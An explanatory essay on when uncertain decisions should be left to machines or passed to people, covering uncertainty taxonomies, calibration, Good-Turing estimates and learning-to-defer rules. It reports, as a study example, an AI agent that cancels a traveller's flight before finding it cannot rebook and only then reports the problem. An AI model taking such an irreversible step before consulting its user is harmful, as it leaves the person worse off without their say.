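# When a Decision Is Too Uncertain to Automate, and How People and AI Systems Can Tell Each Other What They Do Not Know

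## What makes a decision too uncertain to automate?

Automated decision-making means leaving a choice to a machine, as when a thermostat turns on the heating or a bank's software declines a card payment. Machine learning has widened the range of such choices, and AI agents (programs built on large language models that carry out tasks by operating other software) now book travel and edit files for their users. Nearly all of these choices involve some uncertainty, which usually doesn't prevent automation. A bank cannot tell whether a given payment is fraudulent, but it has records of how often similar payments were, and it can reverse a mistake the next day. Other choices depend on odds nobody has measured, goals people dispute, or events nobody has imagined. Researchers in decision theory, statistics, engineering and AI have studied how to tell these cases apart, when a machine should hand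 a choice to a person, and how each should tell the other what it does not know.

A hypothetical water company decides every hour which pumps to run. One night its sensors raise a contamination alarm with a pattern that nobody on the staff has seen before. Its board also has to choose the size of a reservoir that should last fifty years.

The pumps are the easy case to automate. Forecasts of how much water the town will use at seven tomorrow morning are inexact, but records from thousands of past mornings show how large the errors tend to be. Everyone agrees on the aim, which is full tanks at the lowest electricity bill, and the software's designers accounted for nearly everything that can happen.

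The reservoir decision lacks most of this. Nobody has reliable odds for a six-year drought in the 2060s. The goal is also unsettled, since households want low bills, farmers want irrigation and anglers want water left in the river, and rainfall records can't settle how to weigh these interests. With the alarm, the list of possibilities may itself be incomplete. The operator's screen lists a faulty sensor, a burst main and a dozen familiar chemicals, but the true cause may be none of them. A possibility that the decider has not thought of, and so has given no probability, is an unknown unknown. The company may therefore not know the odds, the goal or what belongs on the list, and all three problems can affect the same decision.

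Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, draw a related line between small-world problems, in which the decider can list the relevant states and options, and large-world problems, in which goals and states are only partly known or cannot be known. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path as the shorter one, and it is right. The left path also has no trees, and the hiker slips in the rain and is hurt. The tool gave a correct answer to a question that was too narrow. (Decision theorists have formal names for the two ends of this range, risk where the outcomes and their probabilities are good enough to use, and deep uncertainty where the parties do not know them or cannot agree on them.)

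### From full automation to a human decision

Automating a decision means letting a system's output take effect without a person deciding that case. For example, pump software might start a pump at two in the morning without anyone reviewing the decision. At the other extreme, a board decides how large a reservoir should be with no machine involved.

Clarifying is close to the automated end. The system asks for a missing piece of information and then carries on with the decision. The alarm software might ask the night operator whether a crew flushed the main that evening, and clear the alarm if the answer is yes. Advising is further along, since the software recommends an action, such as closing a valve, and the operator decides whether to take it. Deferring is further still, since the software passes the whole decision to the operator.

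A system abstains when it declines to give an answer, whether or not anyone else takes over, so abstaining has no fixed place on the line. If the operator notices the blank screen and acts, the result is much like deferral. Otherwise, the water keeps flowing without anyone having decided that it should.

Researchers use these terms differently. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents estimate and use uncertainty, separates the three acts roughly as above. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents hold back when they should, counts a request for clarification as abstention. A system's abstention rate can therefore cover quite different behaviour.

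A system's builders choose how much autonomy it has. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They point out that a very capable agent can work at a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and that a weak one can run unsupervised on a simple, well-bounded task. An approver formally decides each case, but if they click "yes" to everything, the decision is effectively automated.

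Different parts of a single decision can also be automated to different degrees. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, review decades of work on levels of automation and report that automating how information is gathered and analysed, and how an action is carried out, tends to bring more benefit and less trouble than automating the choice of what to do. For the alarm, software would collect the readings, a person would choose the response, and software would work the valves.

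### Why uncertainty alone does not settle it

A fair coin toss is as uncertain as a two-way event can be, but passing it to a person gains nothing, because a person predicts it no better than a machine. This weakens the common advice, also recorded by Irons and colleagues, that the greater the uncertainty, the stronger the reason to keep a person involved. The advice rests on the argument that experts cope with uncertainty through experience and rules of thumb, and often reach a good-enough answer quickly. That is a reason to hand over a decision only if those methods work on the case at hand. Lin and colleagues find that the best policy hands over a decision when the person's expected loss, plus the loss from asking, is smaller than the machine's. These need not be the cases where the machine is least sure.

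Whether the person does better is an empirical question, and in bail hearings the answer varies by judge. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges in a US city who saw an algorithm's recommendation on each defendant and could overrule it. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most made overrides no better than random ones. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of people. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and seemed to use facts it did not, such as drug problems and whether a defendant could pay bail.

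The Harvard Gazette (2024) describes a study of a different court that found the opposite. In one judge's hearings between 2017 and 2019, the algorithm alone predicted reoffending worse than the judge did. So the company can't safely assume that people handle hard cases better, or that algorithms outperform people in general. It would have to compare its own operators with its own software.

For unknown unknowns, both the model and the person may fail the check. *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions* (2018) defines these as things outside both the model's scope and the person's knowledge and judgement. If that is right, handing the strange alarm to an operator does not by itself reveal the missing cause. But the operator can ring a chemist or send someone to take a sample. The reason to involve a person here is that they can look for new causes to add to the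 list, so an operator without the time or authority to do that adds little.

How much harm an error would do also matters, and so does whether it can be undone. A badly timed pump wastes some electricity, and the next hour's decision can correct it, but nobody can take back contaminated water once people have drunk it. Lin and colleagues observe that help is most valuable before an irreversible step, so even an accurate warning may be useless if it arrives late. Agents often miss this moment. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that cancels a flight, finds that it cannot book a suitable replacement, and only then reports the problem to the traveller, who now has no flight.

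Researchers tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ by one change that makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other, and a model gets credit only if it handles both correctly. Acting at random would score at most 25%. The best model scored 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%. The models all date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the researchers also found that skill at holding back was largely independent of skill at completing tasks, so general progress alone may not make models better at holding back.

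Decisions are also easier to automate when they are repeated. The company times its pumps 8,760 times a year and sees the result within hours, so it can improve even a mediocre rule, but it will build the reservoir only once. Repetition helps only if the results are visible. Bail judges decide constantly, but a judge who detains someone never finds out how that person would have behaved if released.

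These considerations can conflict. Suppose a chemist would judge the alarm far better than the software, but is two hours away. Closing a valve would leave some households without water for an evening, and the company can reopen it. Because the case is uncertain and the stakes are high, it may be sensible to automate the closing and let the chemist decide when to reopen the valve. High uncertainty is a much stronger reason not to automate an irreversible action than not to automate a minor, reversible precaution.

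### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is the usual basis for deciding which cases a machine should hand over. It is the probability that a person or system assigns to its own answer being right. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, distinguish two qualities of confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches results. For example, if confidence is well calibrated, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Discrimination, which they call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

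Suppose the company's software labelled ten past alarms "real" or "false", and laboratory tests later showed that six of the labels were right. Three forecasters each state how likely each label is to be right. Any of these forecasters could be the software itself, rating its own labels.

| Alarm | Label right? | Base-rate forecaster | Sorting forecaster | Overconfident forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
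| 1 | yes | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | yes | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | yes | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | yes | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 5 | no | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 6 | yes | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 7 | yes | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 8 | no | 60% | 40% | 99% |
| 9 | no | 60% | 40% | 99% |
| 10 | no | 60% | 40% | 99% |

The base-rate forecaster gives every label a 60% chance of being right, and 60% of them are right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help staff decide which labels to check. The sorting forecaster is also calibrated (four of the five labels at 80% are right, and two of the five at 40%), and staff can use its forecasts to see which labels are more likely to be wrong. If they check the five labels below 50% by hand, they catch three of the four errors. Checking five labels at random would catch two on average.

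The overconfident forecaster adapts an example from Servajean and Servajean. It gives 100% confidence to every right label and 99% to every wrong one, so its discrimination is perfect but its calibration is very poor. Staff who take the figures at face value check nothing and miss all four errors. But anyone with the past results can see that 99% from this source means "wrong" and relabel the scale accordingly. Relabelling can't help with the base-rate forecaster, because it gives every case the same figure. Poor discrimination is therefore the worse fault when deciding which cases to hand over, though a user who has no record of past results needs calibration just as much.

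Ten cases are far too few to judge calibration, which requires many similar decisions. The company could test its pump software's confidence on a year of hourly decisions. But if a consultant is 80% confident that the larger reservoir is the right choice, the company has no set of similar reservoirs against which to check that figure.

### A defect, or part of the judgement?

These questions involve a deeper disagreement about what uncertainty is. Much technical work treats it as a defect that better data and models should reduce. Many scholars of law and the professions think that some uncertainty is part of sound judgement and that removing it does harm, above all in public decisions.

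The bail study offers the best argument for the defect view. After hearing the case of a person arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, the weaker judges released fewer of the other defendants who came next, by as much as about 12 percentage points according to the NBER summary. The stronger judges showed no such pattern. It is hard to call this discretion worth protecting, since defendants stayed in jail because of someone else's case. A more predictable procedure would have been fairer and more accurate.

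*Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) presents the opposing view through the example of a doctor whose patient keeps returning with vague, changing complaints that might point to abuse at home. Software can estimate the probability of each disease, but it is much less clear what a probability would mean for deciding whether to ask the patient directly, given the dangers of disclosure, or what to write in the record. The paper distinguishes uncertainty caused by missing data from uncertainty caused by contested interpretation, where competent doctors can read the same facts differently and a further test would not resolve their disagreement. It also argues that a percentage draws attention to whatever it measures, while an open question widens what the doctor looks for, and that professionals who see only percentages may lose the habit of looking more widely. This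 last claim is plausible, but the paper supports it with argument and examples, not a trial.

Elliott (2025), in *Deploying AI in Uncertain Environments*, applies this point to public institutions. Legal systems keep some rules vague on purpose so that courts can adapt them as norms change. An AI system that applies one fixed reading of such a rule has arguably changed the law. His example is a US appeals judge who asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. Elliott gave GPT-4 similar interpretive questions and found that it tended to give surface-level readings and occasionally gave different answers to the same prompt. These results are preliminary and come from an old model, but the argument does not depend on them, since a better model would still have to pick a reading. Elliott also accepts that reducing uncertainty can bring benefits, and wants a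 way to say when it should not be reduced.

In *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the UK public sector, one public servant said AI should not make decisions that affect benefit payments or claims. Another described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and, on reading the summary, found that it described something completely different. This is a good reason to read AI summaries, but it offers little support for the idea that uncertainty is valuable, because the summary was simply wrong and the error didn't involve anyone's interpretation.

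Much of the dispute depends on whether more information would bring reasonable people to agree. Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed in their comparison, so it tests how well judges identify the riskier defendants, not how many people a court should release. The defect view has strong evidence on how well judges identify risk. But records of past misconduct cannot determine how many people to release, because that depends on how much risk a city will accept for the sake of people's liberty. The reservoir decision divides in the same way. Hydrologists should narrow the range of their rainfall forecasts as far as they can, but the board and the public will still have to argue about the river and the bills.

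In practice the two parts are hard to separate. A researcher on the single-judge study, quoted in the Harvard Gazette, thought the algorithm had failed because its setting was too harsh. That could mean its estimate of how defendants behave was wrong, or that it was set with a low tolerance for releasing anyone who might reoffend. A judge who sees only a recommendation of cash bail cannot tell which is the case.

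## How can you tell whether the odds are known?

An insurer cannot tell which houses will burn down next year, but it knows from past fires roughly how many will, and it can spread the cost over everyone's premiums. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no comparable record. The economist Frank Knight based a theory of profit on this contrast, which is also the starting point for many later attempts to say when odds are known.

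Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, asks whether the person deciding can group a case with others like it. Throws of a die are alike in everything except chance, so anyone can work out the odds in advance. Houses differ, so the insurer sorts them into groups and counts the fires in each. For the factory there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances", so the manufacturer has only an estimate and a second estimate of how far to trust the first. Knight reserves "risk" for odds that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the rest, which gives "uncertainty" a narrower meaning than it has in everyday use.

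He did not think the line was sharp. Nothing is wholly unique, so the manufacturer could always count successful factory extensions elsewhere if he defined similarity loosely enough. When there are no records of similar cases, people can also check the record of the person making the forecast. The reservoir is a one-off, but the company can check the consultant's other forecasts. A business that faces many measurable risks can pool them and treat the losses as a regular cost. Otherwise it depends on somebody's judgement, and the best it can do is choose that person well.

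### Grids, levels and quadrants

Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, popularised a different scheme at a press briefing in 2002, though people in American defence procurement were already using its terms in the late 1960s. Besides unknown unknowns, it includes known knowns, which are settled facts, and known unknowns, which are questions the decider knows to be open. Later writers added a fourth category, the unknown known. In a water company, this might be something a retired fitter knows but nobody has asked about. The scheme can prompt people to look for what they have missed, but it doesn't separate known odds from unknown ones. Tomorrow's demand for water and a six-year drought in the 2060s are both known unknowns, but the company has usable odds only for the first.

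*Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) uses a five-level scale. The first level is determinism, which nobody attains. The second is statistical uncertainty, where a probability distribution adequately describes the possible errors. Under scenario uncertainty, analysts can describe a range of plausible futures but not how likely each one is, because they don't understand the mechanisms well enough. Under recognised ignorance, they know that even their basis for writing scenarios is weak. Under total ignorance, they are unaware of how little they know.

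Uncertainty is at the statistical level only if the model describes the system reasonably well and the data behind it represent the conditions in which people will use the model. A forecast can include a margin of error even when neither is true.

Walker and colleagues want planners to match their approach to the level of uncertainty. They borrow a comparison between Captain Cook, who could chart his course round the globe years ahead, and Lewis and Clark, who explored the American West expecting forks in the route without knowing where they would be. People in Lewis and Clark's position need a plan that works in many situations or is easy to change.

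In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, Andy Stirling (2012), a science policy researcher, replaces the single scale with two separate questions. He asks how well people know the possible outcomes and how well they know the likelihoods. If they know both well, he calls the condition risk, and ordinary calculation works. If only the likelihoods are doubtful, he calls it uncertainty and recommends ranges, scenarios and tests of how much the answer depends on each assumption.

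Ambiguity is doubt about the outcomes themselves. Much of the dispute over genetically modified crops was about whether "harm" meant illness, damage to ecosystems or corporate control of seed, and people could still disagree about that after seeing every consequence. Stirling wants experts and the public to work through the rival definitions together. Ignorance is doubt about both outcomes and likelihoods. For ignorance, Stirling's earlier article *Keep it complex* (2010) suggests asking how reversible each path is and pursuing several paths at once as a hedge. He also insists that the four conditions describe how people regard their knowledge, not how good it objectively is, so two honest engineers may put the same decision under different conditions.

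### Chance and missing knowledge

Engineers and machine-learning researchers often divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) is chance variation, and epistemic uncertainty is missing knowledge. The usual advice is to leave a margin for aleatoric uncertainty and collect more data to reduce epistemic uncertainty.

However, the boundary between chance and missing knowledge depends on the model. A coin toss is chance to most people, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge for anyone who could measure the coin's full physical state. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, similarly notes that measuring one more feature can reduce uncertainty that looked irreducible. For example, the pump software's errors may look random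 until somebody adds school holidays to the forecast.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure missing knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. Suppose only two explanations of a fault remain, and the water is certainly safe if one is true and certainly unsafe if the other is. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes conflicting definitions that give opposite results in this case. Epistemic uncertainty is very high if it means disagreement between the remaining explanations, but close to zero if it depends on how many remain.

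Collecting more data may not help at all. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which all the data come from one place, where the results are fair coin flips. The question is about another place, where a hidden switch fixes the result. The odds stay at fifty-fifty even after a million more observations from the first place, but a single observation from the second would answer the question.

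For the water company, the hidden switch might be whether an old pipe still joins a factory's drains to the main. If the routine sensors read the same either way, another decade of readings won't help, but someone could find out by looking under the right manhole cover. Young therefore distinguishes missing knowledge that more of the same data can reduce from missing knowledge that only a different source can reduce. In practice the difference is one of degree. If one routine reading in 10,000 came from the right spot, the company would eventually learn the answer, but a thousand readings would probably not include one from that spot.

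### The three decisions compared

| Scheme | Pump timing | Unfamiliar alarm | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's risk and uncertainty | Risk | Uncertainty, unless staff can group it with earlier alarms | Uncertainty |
| Known and unknown unknowns | Known unknown | Known unknown if the cause is on the list, unknown unknown if it is not | Known unknowns, and probably some unknown unknowns |
| Five levels | Statistical uncertainty | Recognised ignorance | Scenario uncertainty |
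| Stirling's matrix | Risk | Ignorance | Uncertainty and ambiguity |
| Chance and missing knowledge | Mostly chance | Missing knowledge | Both, with the disputed goals fitting neither |

The schemes agree about the pumps and disagree most about the alarm. The alarm is close to the worst case on the five-level scale and in Stirling's matrix. It looks much more manageable under the split between chance and missing knowledge, because it already has a definite cause, which a laboratory might find by morning. How little the company knows is separate from how easily it could find out, and both affect whether to act now or wait.

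Walker and colleagues' scale has no place for the quarrel between farmers and anglers over the reservoir, because they deliberately take the modeller's point of view and set aside policymakers' doubts about how to value the results. Stirling includes a quadrant for this kind of disagreement. A company that used only the five levels could commission excellent rainfall scenarios and never notice that its customers disagreed about what the reservoir was for.

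People can use the same term for different kinds of uncertainty. Walker and colleagues note that some writers use "ontological uncertainty" for chance variation. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses it for doubt about whether the analyst has chosen adequate variables and categories. An engineer who uses the term in a memo to the board should say which meaning they intend.

### Checks to run on a particular decision

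People can examine a decision without settling these disputes. A useful first step is to write down the possible outcomes, but this often fails because the question is vague. "Will the reservoir be big enough?" has no probability until someone defines "enough", whereas "Will storage fall below 20% in any month before 2076?" could have one. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018), from the European Food Safety Authority, says that uncertainty about an ill-defined question cannot be quantified at all. It adds that even when a question is well defined, a particular assessor may be unable to quantify the uncertainty with the evidence available.

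If the outcomes are clear, the company can look for a record of similar cases, counting cases rather than data points. Fifty years of daily rainfall contain more than 18,000 readings but only eight separate six-year stretches. Suppose none of the eight was a six-year drought. If the true chance were 31% per stretch, and the stretches were independent, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no droughts in eight stretches (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The record is therefore compatible with anything from almost no risk to a risk of nearly one in three. Applying that range to the 2060s also assumes that the climate then will resemble the past.

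Comparing independent models can also help, although disagreement between them is more useful than agreement. Stirling summarises 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave tiny margins of error or none, yet their results differed by orders of magnitude, enough to justify almost any ranking of the technologies. Someone who read only one study could easily have thought the odds were known.

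Agreement among models may only mean that they share data or assumptions. Young proves that under some training methods, the members of an ensemble (a set of neural networks trained separately on one problem) converge on the same answer while the real uncertainty remains. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes one safeguard, a scale that Kandlikar and colleagues proposed for climate science, which bases confidence on the quality of the evidence as well as on how far experts agree.

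Known odds can also go out of date, so feedback has to arrive soon enough to correct any errors. Feedback on the pumps takes hours, but the reservoir's first real test may come after everyone who chose its size has retired. If a shortage can develop in three years and a new pipeline takes ten to build, even an accurate annual review will reveal the problem too late.

Sometimes the odds seem unknown only because a specific piece of information is missing. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that instructions such as "use judgement" and "pass complex cases to a person" often conceal a known variable whose value is missing. They find the variable by comparing a case where a rule worked with a similar one where it failed. One of their examples is a rule that staff should empathise with an upset customer before discussing a solution. The rule backfires when the customer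 wants to hear a refund amount and gets more sympathy instead. The missing value is what the customer needs, so the instruction becomes "hand the case over when you cannot tell what this customer needs".

The company could treat its alarms the same way. Suppose a rule lets operators ignore a brief spell of cloudy water, and the rule works after a crew has flushed a main but fails after a burst. Instead of using their judgement about cloudy water, operators could then check a work log or phone someone to find out whether a crew flushed that main tonight.

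If every variable has a value and the readings still make no sense, Li and Zhao would look for a new variable instead of adjusting an old threshold. At that point the operator should start to doubt the list of causes. Li and Zhao propose this method for testing, but they see an obstacle in its reliance on staff to describe their failures, because people are less candid when a permanent record links failures to names.

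### Estimating how often something new will turn up

The company can use its log of past alarms to estimate the chance that the next alarm will be of a type it has never logged. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of types logged exactly once, divided by the total number of alarms logged. If the log contains 2,000 alarms and 30 types appear exactly once, the estimate is 30/2,000, or 1.5%.

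This works because, if the alarms came in random order, each of the 2,000 was equally likely to come last. The last alarm would have been of a new type only if it was one of the 30 whose type appears once in the log, so the chance of that was 30 in 2,000. The same chance applies to the next alarm, provided that it comes from the same source as the others.

If type *i* has probability pᵢ, the expected number of one-off types among n alarms is the sum over all types of n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that an alarm is of a type absent from the n − 1 before it.

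The estimate is rough, since a count of 30 could easily have been 20 or 40, which would give 1% or 2%. It applies only before anyone looks at the readings. Once the operator sees a pattern that matches nothing in the log, the chance that the type is new is far higher than 1.5%. The estimate also depends on how staff sort the alarms, which is Knight's problem of grouping cases again. If they count every distinct set of readings as its own type, all 2,000 are one-offs and the estimate is 100%. If they use only two types, "sensor" and "water", and have seen each many times, it is zero.

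The estimate fails when future alarms don't arise in the same way as past ones. If the company starts taking water from a second river, the 1.5% may still be accurate for the first river, but the old counts contain no information about the second. Software that checks whether a particular reading looks unfamiliar may detect the change, but that is a different method. Bursts of alarms can also distort the estimate. If a new pollutant sets off twelve alarms in one night, its type never counts as a one-off, although it was a single surprise. The company can fix this by counting incidents instead of alarms.

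### Does every uncertainty have a probability?

Many statisticians reject Knight's distinction. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s and Leonard Savage in 1954 developed the view, now called Bayesian, that a probability is a person's degree of belief and that their choices reveal it. For example, someone who would pay up to 40p for a ticket worth £1 if a severe drought comes before 2076 gives that drought a probability of 40%.

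Such beliefs need no record of past droughts, but they must be consistent with each other. The same person might also pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if no such drought comes. A trader could then sell them both tickets for £1.10, and they would lose 10p whatever the weather, because they would collect exactly £1. Ramsey and de Finetti argued that beliefs must obey the rules of probability to avoid sure losses of this kind. Savage reached a similar result from preferences, showing that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they had a probability for every event.

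If this is right, the board cannot avoid taking a view on how likely a severe drought is. Suppose the larger reservoir costs £40 million more and would save £200 million if a severe drought came. A board that cares only about average cost should build it if the chance of drought is above 20%, so its decision implies a view on whether the chance is above or below that figure. Knight conceded something close to this when he accepted that a man who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls would have to act as though the chances were equal if he were forced to bet.

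Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, challenged the Bayesian view in 1961 with a different urn. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Given a choice between winning £100 if a ball drawn at random is red and winning £100 if it is black, most people choose red. Given a choice between winning £100 if the ball is red or yellow and winning £100 if it is black or yellow, most choose black or yellow.

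No single probability for black fits both choices. Preferring red in the first choice implies that the chance of black is below one third. In the second choice, the chance of black or yellow is two thirds, and the chance of red or yellow is one minus the chance of black. Preferring black or yellow therefore implies that the chance of black is above one third. People seem to avoid unknown odds simply because they are unknown, which violates Savage's conditions. Ellsberg reports that some people, including Savage himself, kept to such choices after thinking them over.

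Some Bayesians answer that the choices are mistakes, like errors in arithmetic. Howard Raiffa supported this view by proposing that people toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. Whatever the mixture, this gives them exactly a one-third chance of winning, the same as betting on red, so the unknown mixture is no reason to prefer red. Others suspect that people fear the urn is rigged. If people expect the organisers to remove whichever colour they bet on, their choices are cautious rather than inconsistent.

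A Bayesian can describe the difference between known and unknown odds by how far new evidence would move them. If every number of black balls from 0 to 60 is treated as equally likely, the chance of drawing black is one third, the same as red. After someone draws a black ball and puts it back, the chance of black on the next draw rises to about 45%, while the chance of red stays at one third. So although the two colors were equally good for a single bet, only the odds of black were worth investigating before betting.

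Raiffa's trick works because the two colours are interchangeable, but the company has no coin toss that turns an unknown chance of drought into a known one. The rule against sure losses doesn't help much either, since it requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other. One hydrologist can put the chance of severe drought at 5% and another at 60% without breaking the rule, and if the threshold is 20%, they recommend different reservoirs.

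Stirling gives a similar answer to the claim that a probability is always available. He accepts that people can assign subjective probabilities under what he calls uncertainty, but denies that these yield a single objective figure. The Bayesians seem right that the board must act on some view of the odds, but others seem free to reject that view, as Stirling argues. This matters for automation because software built on the first hydrologist's 5% would apply it in every run, and its users could easily mistake one person's belief for a measurement.

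### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Even a committed Bayesian has to start from a list of possible states of the world, as Savage's theory does, and nobody can assign a probability to an event they have never imagined. Economists and philosophers call this problem unawareness. Stirling gives the example of halogenated hydrocarbons, industrial chemicals that seemed inert and harmless. Formal assessments of their risks at first omitted damage to the ozone layer, so assessors could not have given it even a low probability.

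The company can add "something else" to the list and use the Good-Turing estimate of 1.5% as its probability. But an expected loss is a probability multiplied by a cost, and nobody knows what "something else" would cost. At 1.5%, a £10,000 nuisance would add £150 to the expected loss from the next alarm, while a £100 million poisoning would add £1.5 million.

Another difficulty arises when someone discovers a new possibility, because ordinary Bayesian updating only moves probability among the possibilities already on the list and cannot add one. Suppose the operator gives a sensor fault 60%, a burst main 30% and a familiar chemical 10%, and a chemist then suggests an algal toxin that nobody had considered. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that people should make room for a new possibility while keeping the old ones in the same proportions. If the toxin gets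 20%, the others fall to 48%, 24% and 8%. The rule does not determine the toxin's 20%, and the old proportions may be wrong if, for example, algae also clog sensors.

More careful calculation would not have added the toxin to the old list. Stirling reports that people outside formal risk assessment were the first to notice early warnings about ozone, brain diseases such as BSE, and chemicals that disrupt hormones. A water company therefore has good reason to pass customers' complaints about taste and smell to the control room, even when every sensor reads normal.

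## When should a machine hand a decision to a person?

When an alarm reaches the control room, the company's software can label it "real" or "false" or pass it to a reviewer. In 1970 C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, published a rule for the simplest version of this choice, in which a machine either answers or declines, with a fixed penalty for declining. The machine should answer only when the expected penalty for an error is lower than the penalty for declining.

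If the machine's best answer has probability p of being wrong and an error costs L, answering costs p × L on average. Declining costs c whether or not that answer is right, so answering is cheaper when p is below c/L. For example, if a wrong label on a routine alarm costs the company £1,000 and declining costs £20 for a review, the software should answer when its chance of error is below 2%. Lin and colleagues note that this threshold depends on the costs and not on the model, so a better model will meet it more often but won't change it.

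Chow's rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. David Madras and colleagues in 2018, and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag in 2020, developed learning to defer, which also accounts for the reviewer's errors. If the reviewer is wrong with probability h, the expected loss from handing over is c + h × L, so the machine should defer when p is greater than h + c/L.

| Reviewer's chance of error | Average cost of handing over | Defer when the machine's chance of error exceeds |
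|---|---|---|
| 0% | £20 | 2% |
| 3% | £20 + £30 = £50 | 5% |
| 15% | £20 + £150 = £170 | 17% |

If the software has a 10% chance of mislabelling an alarm, relying on its label costs £100 on average. The software should pass that alarm to a reviewer who errs on 3% of such cases, but use its own label if the reviewer errs on 15%.

The company has to use the reviewer's error rate on the alarms that would reach them. Someone who errs on 3% of all alarms may err on 15% of the ones that are hard for the software to classify, because strange readings can mislead both the reviewer and the software. If the company used the 3% figure anyway, it would pay for reviews that made its decisions worse.

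### What wrong confidence costs

Suppose the software reports 96% confidence on a group of alarms but is right on only 85% of them. Its reported chance of error is 4%, below the 5% threshold, so it labels the alarms itself. The company expects to lose £40 per alarm but loses £150 on average. Using the reviewer with the 3% error rate would have cost £50 per alarm, so the software's overconfidence wastes £100 per alarm.

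With the 15% reviewer, the same overconfidence costs the company nothing. Handing the decision over would cost £170, so the software is still cheaper at its true error rate. An incorrect confidence figure changes the decision only when it and the true figure fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Underconfidence can also waste money. If the software reports 90% confidence but is right 98% of the time, the company pays £50 for each review when the software's label would have cost £20.

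A company that always reviews the least certain tenth of its alarms avoids this problem, because it uses the confidence figures only to rank the alarms. But this rule doesn't take cost into account, and the company will review a tenth of the alarms even on a night when all of them are routine.

So far we have assumed that both kinds of error cost the same, which is rarely true. Suppose that clearing an alarm when the water is contaminated costs £1,000, closing a valve on clean water costs £50, and the reviewer gets 3% of alarms wrong, whether or not the water is contaminated. If the software estimates a 1% chance of contamination, it should clear the alarm. At 50%, it should close the valve without a review, because closing it costs £25 on average and a review would cost about £36. A review is worth paying for only when the chance of contamination is between about 2% and 36%.

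Reviewers also have limited time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) gives each reviewer a maximum workload and assigns cases to minimise the total cost of errors. Suppose two alarms are waiting, one review slot is left, and each error again costs £1,000. On an unfamiliar pattern, the software has a 30% chance of error and the reviewer 28%. On a cloudy-water alarm, the figures are 12% and 2%. Reviewing the unfamiliar pattern saves £20 in expected errors and costs £20, so the company gains nothing. Reviewing the cloudy-water alarm saves £100 for the same £20, a gain of £80. Software that passed on its least certain case would use the slot on the unfamiliar pattern.

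### Two ways to build the rule

The simpler design keeps the uncertainty estimate separate from the deferral rule. Developers train a classifier (a model that assigns labels) in the usual way, estimate how uncertain it is about each case, and send cases with uncertainty above a threshold to a human reviewer. They can move the threshold without retraining the classifier and need no record of how people decide. However, the rule treats two cases the same if the classifier is equally uncertain about them, even if the reviewer would find one easy and the other baffling.

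The other design trains the deferral rule and the classifier together. For each past case, let r be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers. Training then looks for the lowest average of

(1 − r) × (machine's loss) + r × (person's loss + cost of asking).

Joint training lets the classifier be poor at cases that it will hand over anyway, which may help it do better on the rest.

In practice developers can't minimise this average directly, because a small change to a model usually leaves its number of errors the same and so doesn't show which way to adjust it. They minimise a smooth substitute instead. Mozannar and Sontag showed that common substitutes based on confidence can lead to the wrong rule even with unlimited data. They fixed this by adding "defer" to the list of labels, so that the model learns when to choose it just as it learns when to choose "real" or "false".

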